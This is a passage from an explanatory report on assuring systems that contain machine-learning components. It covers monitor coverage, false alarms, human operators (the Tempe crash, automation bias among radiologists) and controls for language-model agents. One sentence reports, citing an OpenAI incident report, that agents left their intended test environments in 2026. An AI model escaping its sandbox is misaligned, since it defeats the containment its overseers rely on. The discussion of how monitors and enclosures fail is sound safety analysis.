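The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_B is now the probability that B is *imperfect*, not its failure rate. Difficult demands no longer invalidate the bound, because step 2 already uses the worst case for them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later repeated, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, that the product is valid only if B is simple enough that it could be perfect.

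The assessors do not know either probability exactly, and one doubt may affect both. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if any of them is justified. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no shared fault.

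The example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, which gives a bound of about 1 in 50,000. If these figures applied to the robot, a picker's yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 28,000 under the earlier assumptions about collisions. If P_A and P_B both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often reject claims much below that level for any system, and nuclear guidance recommends the same limit for common-cause failures.

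A learned component can serve as A if the owner has tested it well enough to estimate P_A. Nobody can credibly claim that a guard relying on learned perception is perfect, so such a guard cannot serve as B.

Even the laser scanner qualifies only under certain conditions. Its program might apply the braking rule perfectly, but fog would still make its distance measurements wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say that a perfect monitor is of little use if the property it checks is a poor indicator of the danger, and that one failure in the final testing invalidates the claim of perfection. The owner already knows that the scanner fails in fog, so they would have to keep the robots out of fog by some equally dependable means before using the bound.

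For a component that runs continuously under a monitor, the same reasoning limits the rate of unhandled failures to

M + F_A × P_B,

where F_A is the component's rate of dangerous failures and M is the rate of failures caused by anything it shares with the monitor, such as a sensor or a power supply. Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the shared parts cause a failure once in 100,000 hours. The total is then 11 failures in a million hours, 10 of which come from the shared parts. Giving the monitor its own sensor would do far more good here than a more rigorous proof of its software.

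Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that thoroughly verified software has a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They admit nobody had experience assessing such probabilities when they wrote, so the figures are expert judgements rather than measurements.

### Retraining can weaken a guard that has not changed

Retraining changes which failures reach the guard. In the fog example, the network misses 900 people in clear air and 100 in fog per million crossings. Suppose the owner retrains it on thousands of new clear-air pictures, and it then misses 90 people in clear air and 120 in fog. Total misses fall from 1,000 to 210, but the scanner catches only 89 of those 210. Its coverage therefore falls from 89% to 42%, and unhandled misses rise from 109 to 121.

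Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor, which was a conventional program, braked if laser measurements showed an obstacle too close ahead. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version with the same monitor through 2,400 test drives with different routes and traffic. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

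| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran alone, but 18% more often when both ran with the monitor. Training had taught the network to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor would have braked successfully, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent.

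An owner who measured coverage on the second version and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor on. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles, and they say the experiment cannot show whether the effect is common or rare. It does show that a safety case cannot assume the effect is absent. They conclude that the owner has to assess the component and the monitor together after every change to the component. After retraining, the warehouse robot's owner could still rely on the evidence that the scanner and brakes work, but would have to measure the coverage again.

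Coverage measured separately for each condition is more likely to remain valid after retraining. If the scanner catches at least 95% of the network's misses in every condition, its overall coverage cannot fall below 95% just because retraining shifts misses from one condition to another. The owner would still have to check that the misses within each condition were of the same kind as before.

### The cost of false alarms

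Since dangerous failures are rare, even a fairly accurate guard can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the scanner stops the robot needlessly at 1% of the crossings where the network has made no mistake. It then makes 9,990 needless stops in a million crossings. In the fog example it catches 891 misses, so about eleven in twelve of its stops are needless.

A needless stop can cause an accident as well as a delay. Terrosi and colleagues note that a car which brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, a frequent event in road tests of some self-driving vehicles. Their simulation excluded such accidents by letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of the moments when the car was safe. At ten simulation steps a second, 0.5% would mean one false alert for every 20 seconds of driving, if each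 step counts as one moment. Some of these alerts were early warnings of a real crash, and many probably came in clusters. Even so, the monitor could hardly have braked at every alert on a real road.

Whether a guard does more good than harm depends on how dangerous its own stops are. If one undetected crossing in 100 ends in a collision, as assumed earlier, catching 891 undetected crossings prevents about nine collisions. If the guard braked so hard that one needless stop in 1,000 tipped the shelves onto somebody, its 9,990 needless stops would cause about ten accidents. The robot therefore brakes gently, even though its guard then has to act earlier and stops it more often.

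*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures of a monitor's effects. *Safety gain* compares the system's safety with and without the monitor, and is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous. *Residual hazard* compares the monitored system with an ideal one. *Availability cost* is the useful operation that the monitor prevents.

A false alarm nearly caused a disaster on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the Airbus A300 had stalled several times and was rolling violently while the pilots tried to recover. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and took it to mean that the aircraft's data connection had failed. It reset the connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor worked as intended, but its designers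 had not allowed for an aircraft that really was rolling that fast.

Trying to prevent false alarms can weaken a guard's protection. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in control was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The aircraft's warning computer ignored a separate fuel-level monitor unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count the faulty one as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

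If false alarms lead warehouse staff to switch off a scanner with 99% coverage for a tenth of the working day, its effective coverage falls to 89.1%, as in the fog example. A less sensitive scanner with 95% coverage would be safer if it gave few enough false alarms for the staff to leave it on. It would let through 50 misses per million crossings instead of 109.

### What reliability models can supply

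All these calculations need the learned component's failure rate. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates that matter for safety. They mentioned one team that claimed to have done it for an aviation system but withheld important details of its method, so others could not check it.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a reliability model that estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel an input drawn at random from real use. The model combines the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use, with *robustness evidence*, which shows how often the classifier's answer becomes wrong when an input changes slightly. In outline, the method divides the possible inputs into small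 regions, estimates the error rate in each, and averages these rates, weighted by how often inputs from each region occur. The result can include confidence bounds. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

Such a model can supply *p* but not the coverage, and *p* alone can be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose fog becomes twice as common in the warehouse and everything else stays the same. The network's misses rise from 1,000 to about 1,100 per million crossings, which the owner might ignore. But unhandled misses rise from 109 to 209, because the scanner catches none of the extra ones. The owner therefore needs separate estimates for each condition as well as the average. The model's division into regions could help provide these, but only if the operational profile gives the correct frequency of fog.

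The model also uses the error rate per input, but the robot's risk depends on errors per crossing. A picker who takes two seconds to cross appears in 20 images if the camera takes ten a second. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images. If its errors were unrelated, it would almost never miss the same picker in all 20. If they all came from one picker whose dark coat hid him in every image, it would completely miss one crossing in 100, with the same error rate per image.

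## When does adding a human operator reduce the risk?

A person who watches a learned component is another guard, and reduces the risk only by the share of dangerous failures they catch in time. An operator can recognise dangers that no scanner measures, but the share they catch depends on how much time they have to respond, what they can see and how much else they have to do.

### What operators can be asked to do

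| Control | Failure it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Approval before action | A wrong recommendation or plan, before it has any effect |
| Override | A wrong action that is already under way |
| Alarm response | A fault that a monitor can detect but no automatic fallback can handle |
| Second reader | Something that the first reader, human or software, missed or misjudged |
| Procedures | Use outside the intended conditions, or a skipped check |
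| Training | An operator who does not recognise an error or does not know how to respond |
| Workload limits | Errors that people overlook because they are tired, distracted or dealing with something else |

Approval, override, alarm response and second reading catch the component's failures. Procedures, training and workload limits make the operator less likely to fail.

Adelard distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a *human in command*, the component acts only on request and only on specified tasks. A *human in the loop* approves all the component's decisions, or only the most important ones. A *human on the loop* supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard thinks a human in the loop is the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, but warns that it may not suit systems that decide quickly or process large volumes of data.

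How much oversight a system needs, and what kind is possible, depends mainly on three factors in Adelard's account:

- **Criticality of the function.** Oversight should be in proportion to the harm that a failure could cause. For some highly critical functions, the owner may have to do without a learned component.
- **Level of autonomy.** The more independently a component acts, the harder it is for people to detect and control its failures. If it makes decisions in real time, they may only be able to review logs and trends afterwards, so the owner may have to reduce its autonomy.
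- **Interface.** Screens, logs and procedures determine whether operators can find out what the component is doing and why.

### Four conditions for a useful operator

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, applies six dimensions of human control to military systems, using a list developed by a NATO research team. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, and time to decide. They also need to understand the situation, understand the system, and predict its behaviour. For an operator who serves as a safety control, these dimensions reduce to four practical conditions, with one addition about where the information comes from.

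The operator needs enough *time* to notice the problem and finish acting on it. They also need *information that does not come from the learned component*. If the warehouse supervisor's screen shows only the people the network has detected, it will show an empty aisle when the network misses someone. Plain video would avoid this, though in fog neither the supervisor nor the network would see the person.

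The operator also needs the *skill* to do the task unaided, because otherwise they cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Finally, they need the *authority* to stop the system. A supervisor whose manager complains about every lost minute may hesitate to press the stop button.

### From alarm to completed action

Suppose a monitor alerts the supervisor when a robot is 10 metres from a picker who is standing still. The supervisor takes one second to react to the alarm, two to find the right camera picture, two to understand it and one to press the stop button, for a total of six seconds.

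The time available is

(D − v²/(2a))/v − t,

where D is the distance at the alarm, v the robot's speed, a its braking rate and t the delay before the brakes respond. With the robot's gentle braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s leaves the supervisor 3.7 seconds. It would reach the picker a full second before the supervisor pressed the button. At 1 m/s the supervisor has 9.2 seconds, with 3.2 to spare. Halving the speed therefore more than doubles the time available, and makes the supervisor useful as a control.

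The supervisor also has to be free when the alarm sounds. If each of 20 slow robots raises alarms at random, once every ten minutes on average, the supervisor spends 12 seconds of every minute on alarms. About 11% of alarms then wait longer than the 3.2 seconds to spare, so the supervisor's coverage can be no higher than 89%, even if they never make a mistake. With 50 robots, about 35% of alarms wait too long. Limiting the number of robots per supervisor is therefore itself a safety control.

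### The crash in Tempe

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
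| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Still looking down; an attentive driver leaving the bend could have seen her |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
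| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. During that second the software could check the hazard again, or the operator could take over. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

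The alert came too late to work as a control. It left the operator 0.2 seconds, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph even at full braking. Only watching the road herself could have given her enough time to respond. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

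The operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. The NTSB treats this as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

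Improving a learned component can therefore reduce the operator's coverage, just as further training reduced the monitor's coverage in the simulated car. Suppose a component's dangerous failures fall from one in 1,000 demands to one in 2,000, but the operator becomes less attentive and catches 70% of them instead of 90%. Unhandled failures then rise from one in 10,000 demands to about one in 6,700.

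Uber had also removed or neglected other controls. It had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car with that system either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and the remaining operator had to record events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

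When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and notified a supervisor. Uber also changed the software so that it would brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. These changes gave each operator less to do alone and made the car less dependent on its operators.

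### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists have more time than drivers and examine every image, but wrong suggestions can still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

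Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers prepared the suggestions instead of using a real AI system. They also made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists did not read any images without suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own.

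A small University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, compared mammogram readers' performance with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and used a commercial AI tool six weeks later. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

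A reader working alone would have caught about 71% of the tool's misses. A reader who could see the tool's marks caught about 39%, so roughly twice as many got through. Eye tracking showed that readers who saw the marks paused their gaze on these images slightly less often and more briefly, which suggests that they searched a little less carefully.

False alarms did not have the same effect. In healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have no reason to look again when the tool marks nothing. Two-thirds of the cases contained cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, so the percentages may be different in practice.

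In another small experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings did mislead less experienced readers of brain blood vessel scans. When AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

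### A trial in which AI support helped

The best evidence that a person and a learned component can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that assigned nearly 106,000 women at random to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software decided how many radiologists would read it and helped them look for cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), describe how that procedure worked:

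1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
3. The radiologist first read the images without the software's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then looked again with the marks switched on.
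4. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The table gives the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). It also includes the detection rates that the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites and the workload that Lång and colleagues counted for the first 80,000 women.

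| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues could therefore conclude that AI support does not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, which the trial was designed to test, but not that it reduces them. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity counts every cancer found, including any that would never have harmed the woman.

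### Why the results differ

The Swedish radiologists worked in better conditions than the Uber operator. They had more than a few seconds to decide, and they had to give a verdict on every examination, so they were not waiting for a rare failure. The software also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Their situation was closer to that of the radiologists in the two mammography experiments but, unlike those radiologists, they formed a first opinion of the images before seeing any marks. That opinion was not fully independent, because they could see the risk score from the start. The trial compared complete procedures, so it cannot show how much the reading order, the experience rule and the quality of the software each contributed.

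The experiments by Dratsch and the Nottingham team looked at what readers do when the AI is wrong, while the MASAI trial measured the result over all women, for most of whom the AI was presumably right. A tool can make people worse at catching its errors and still improve the overall result. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 75% of cancers, but with a tool finds 90% of the cancers the tool marks and 40% of those it misses. If the tool marks 85 cancers in 100, the radiologist finds about 82 of the 100. If it marks only 60, the radiologist finds 70, fewer than when working alone. The tool has to mark more than 70 to increase the number found.

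A safety case therefore needs the result for the component and operator together, and the share of the component's failures that the operator catches. If a software update or a new type of X-ray machine made the tool miss more cancers, an owner who knew only the average result from a trial would not know how many of the missed cancers the radiologists would still find.

A second reader's independence matters even when both readers are human. The standard group in MASAI had about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which adding a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that applied in Sweden, a single reader would have found about 4.6 of the 6.8 and missed 2.2, and the second reader would have found only a fifth of those missed. If the two readers' misses had been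 unrelated, the second would have found about two-thirds of them. One reason for the gap is that many interval cancers are hard or impossible to see in the earlier images. Another may be that the second reader could see the first reader's assessment.

Owners can protect independence by hiding one reader's answer from the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI acted as a third reader and the radiologists did not see its results. Any examination above a set risk score went to the joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading outperformed conventional double reading. But the radiologists still have to read every examination, so the hospital saves less work than in MASAI.

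### Watchkeeper and split control

Dividing control between software and people can go wrong even without machine learning. Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with conventional flight-control software and a crew on the ground. Two crashed within two months in 2017, both after taking off from an airfield in west Wales. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the second crash.

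According to Janes, the authority's reports on the two crashes identified shortfalls in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in cold weather. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the authority's former head, criticised the manufacturer Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked. He said they had given its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

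Suppose software and a crew share control of a drone. A blocked sensor reports that the drone is flying too slowly, so the software lowers the nose to gain speed. The crew's screen shows the same false airspeed, so they cannot tell whether the dive is a fault or a correct response. If they override a correct response, they may cause a crash. They need a second source of airspeed and need to know what the software will do when they take over.

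Even when operators suspect that something is wrong, they may be a long way from putting it right. Adelard separates the stages, which for the warehouse might go as follows:

1. **Problem detection.** The supervisor sees a robot slow down late for a picker and suspects a fault.
2. **Problem indication.** She tells the shift engineer.
3. **Error detection.** The engineer replays the video and confirms that the network missed the picker.
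4. **Error indication.** He reports the error to the developers.
5. **Error investigation and explanation.** The developers find that the network often misses people in dark coats.
6. **Error control.** The owner limits all the robots to 1 m/s, so that the error can do less harm.
7. **Error correction.** The developers retrain the network and test it again.

In an emergency, the supervisor has to skip from the first stage to the sixth and stop the robot on suspicion alone. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it is necessary, even if there turns out to be no fault. Uber, by contrast, expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

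### Blame without control

Critics call an operator a *liability sink* if they take the blame for a system they cannot really control. The warehouse supervisor who needs six seconds but has only 3.7 is an example. After an accident, the log will record that she received an alarm and failed to stop the robot in time. Boardman and McNeish call the same danger *nominal human control*. An organisation may include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

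The Tempe crash only partly fits the objection. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. But it also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable.

One reply to the objection is that responsibility keeps operators alert. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people rely less blindly on a system when they feel accountable for their own decisions. This is a good reason to hold radiologists accountable for their diagnoses, but the warehouse supervisor would not have two more seconds to respond as a result of being held accountable.

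Boardman and McNeish's more general reply is to exercise control earlier. Supervision in real time may be impossible because communications fail, events move too fast or one person has too many systems to watch. Even then, people can still decide beforehand where and when to use the system, limit what it may do and define when it must stop. Responsibility then extends to those who make these decisions. Adelard similarly recommends documenting who is responsible for each task, and distinguishes causal, moral and legal responsibility from the duties of a role.

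These replies are reasons to give operators real control, or to place responsibility with the people who have it, but not to keep an operator in name only. If an operator lacks the time, information, skill or authority to stop a hazard, the safety case should assume that the operator provides no protection against it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many uses in safety, employment and public services. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

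- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

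Together the two articles explicitly cover skill and authority. They neither set a minimum time for a response nor require information from outside the AI system, so an owner could provide everything they list and still have a supervisor who acts too late. Telling people about overreliance may not be enough either, since even very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

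## Do these controls work for language models and agents?

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. An *agent* is a language model connected to other software so that it can take a series of actions, such as searching records or placing orders. Guards and operators can still limit the harm from both, mostly by controlling what happens to the output, which is much easier than telling whether the output is right.

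### Text has no safe range

The warehouse robot's guard puts a speed and a distance into a formula, but nobody has such a formula for a medical record. Pplware's *IA que transcreve consultas médicas está a trocar nomes de medicamentos*, which retells a Guardian report, describes a health worker in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who read in an AI-generated summary of her own consultation that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis. The correct entry was "null demyelination", meaning that she had none, and the hospital corrected the record only after she questioned her scan result. Either version would look normal in a medical record, so a monitor that checked length, vocabulary or format would pass both.

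Developers cannot fully specify what they want from a language model or from the robot's network, a problem that *On the Meaning of AI Safety* calls *under-specificity*. People who watch the robot's video afterwards can at least agree whether a person was in the aisle, but two doctors may disagree about whether a language model's summary left out something important.

Agents add a further difficulty because steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. An agent might merge two patient records that look like duplicates, cancel the spare appointment and offer the slot to somebody else. If the records belonged to two patients with the same name, one of them has lost an appointment and an accurate history. An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, too many for engineers to review beforehand.

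### Rules that hand over to a person

A triage chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how urgently they need care. In an example from the University of York, a fixed rule transfers the conversation to a person when the patient uses a listed word such as "suicide". If a conventional program checks each message for these words before the language model receives it, engineers can verify that the rule works for every word on the list, regardless of how the model would have answered.

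They cannot verify that the list is complete. For example, "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" contains none of the obvious words. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and the rule triggers in 700 of them. It also triggers in 990 others, for instance when somebody mentions a relative's suicide. Staff then take over 1,690 conversations, while 300 people who needed them stay with the chatbot. A longer list would catch more of the 300 but also cause more needless handovers. The rule also requires staff to be available at any hour.

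### Limits on what the model may do

Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents information for people to interpret | Finds a patient's last blood test |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | Suggests repeating the test |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits | Books the test in a free slot |
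| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences that affect several systems | Orders tests, changes prescriptions and books treatment |

A conventional program between the model and the hospital's systems can enforce the chosen level. If that program has no command for changing a prescription, the model cannot change one, whatever text it produces. An instruction in the model's *prompt*, the text that tells it what to do, is a much weaker control because the model may not follow it.

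*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model used by hospitals in Taiwan to draft notes for nurses changing shifts. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they moved from procedure to elimination in the conventional order of controls. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it appeared more reliable.

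Adelard expects full autonomy to suit only uses where every possible behaviour is safe. These are uses with no safety significance, or uses where something outside the system limits what it can do, as when a robot works in an enclosed space. Adelard recommends that researchers work out how to assure systems up to limited control before they attempt full autonomy.

For an agent that exists only as software, the enclosure is also software, such as a computer with no network connection or an account with few permissions. Such enclosures can fail. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that agents left their intended test environments in 2026. An owner who relies on an enclosure therefore needs evidence for it as good as the evidence for any other guard. Even a perfect enclosure does not control how the model's text affects readers. A model that can only read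 records and write summaries may still lead a doctor to give the wrong drug.

### Checking a proposal before anyone uses it

A conventional program can sometimes check a language model's proposals, just as Sha's checker confirmed that a list was sorted. For example, if the model plans the routes of all the warehouse robots for the next ten minutes, a conventional program can check that no two robots will occupy the same stretch of aisle at once and that none will enter an aisle where pickers are working.

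If only one plan in 20 passes and each attempt takes two seconds, the owner waits 40 seconds on average for a usable plan. This high failure rate is acceptable because no robot follows a rejected plan, so a failure only delays the owner. If no plan passes before the deadline, the robots stay where they are.

This argument needs a reliable check. Let *s* be the share of plans that are safe and *q* the chance that the check passes an unsafe one. If it passes every safe plan, the share of approved plans that are unsafe is

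(1 − s)q / (s + (1 − s)q).

If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and the model is right half the time, about one in 1,000 approved plans is unsafe. If the model is right only one time in 20, about one in 54 approved plans is unsafe. The model's failure rate therefore matters once the check can make mistakes. Those mistakes may also be systematic. If the program ignores braking distance, it will approve every plan that is unsafe only because of braking distance, and repeated attempts make such a plan more likely to turn up.

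Adelard notes that many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where people may be able to verify the output more easily than during operation. The method does not work for the summary of a consultation, because no conventional program can decide whether a summary is accurate and complete.

### Answers drawn from trusted documents

Another control, *retrieval-augmented generation*, gives the model reliable text to work from. A search program finds relevant passages in a trusted collection, such as a hospital's prescribing guidelines, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that researchers proposed retrieval more often than any other remedy for false statements. The review also reports that retrieval fails when the documents are incomplete,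 outdated or irrelevant.

An owner can reduce those failures by maintaining the collection. Wrong answers drawn from the right document are harder to prevent. For example, a guideline might give 500 mg as the normal adult dose and 250 mg for adults with kidney disease. A doctor asks about a patient with kidney disease, and the model answers "500 mg" with a correct link to the guideline. A conventional program could confirm that the document exists and contains the figure, but the answer would still be double the right dose. The correct link may make the doctor less likely to check.

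Showing the whole passage beside the answer would let the doctor see both doses. Retrieval therefore makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check the answer against the passage.

### Models that check themselves

Developers can also ask a second copy of the model to review the first copy's answer. This risks common-cause failure, because the two copies have the same weights. Recent measurements suggest that using another company's model as the reviewer only partly solves this problem.

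*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to test questions and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so a better model is not necessarily a more independent checker.

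*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which. The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, though weaker models outvoting the strongest one may also have contributed.

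The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three developers forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and an average correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

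√((1 + 2ρ)/3).

With unrelated errors, that would reduce the typical error by 42%. At a correlation of 0.77, it reduces it by only 8%.

The coverage of a model used as a checker is the share of another model's errors that it exposes, which none of these figures measures. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with 6 in common, and give the same wrong answer to 5 of those. They agree on 83% of their shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by all the questions that at least one model got wrong, which here gives 5 of 14, or 36%. If an owner compares the two answers and investigates every disagreement, the second model exposes the 5 of the first model's 10 errors that it doesn't repeat, so its coverage is 50%.

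A checker that sees the first model's answer might do better, because finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding one, or it might do worse, because a plausible answer may mislead it. As with any other guard, the owner would have to test the checker on the first model's real errors.

### AI note-taking in the NHS

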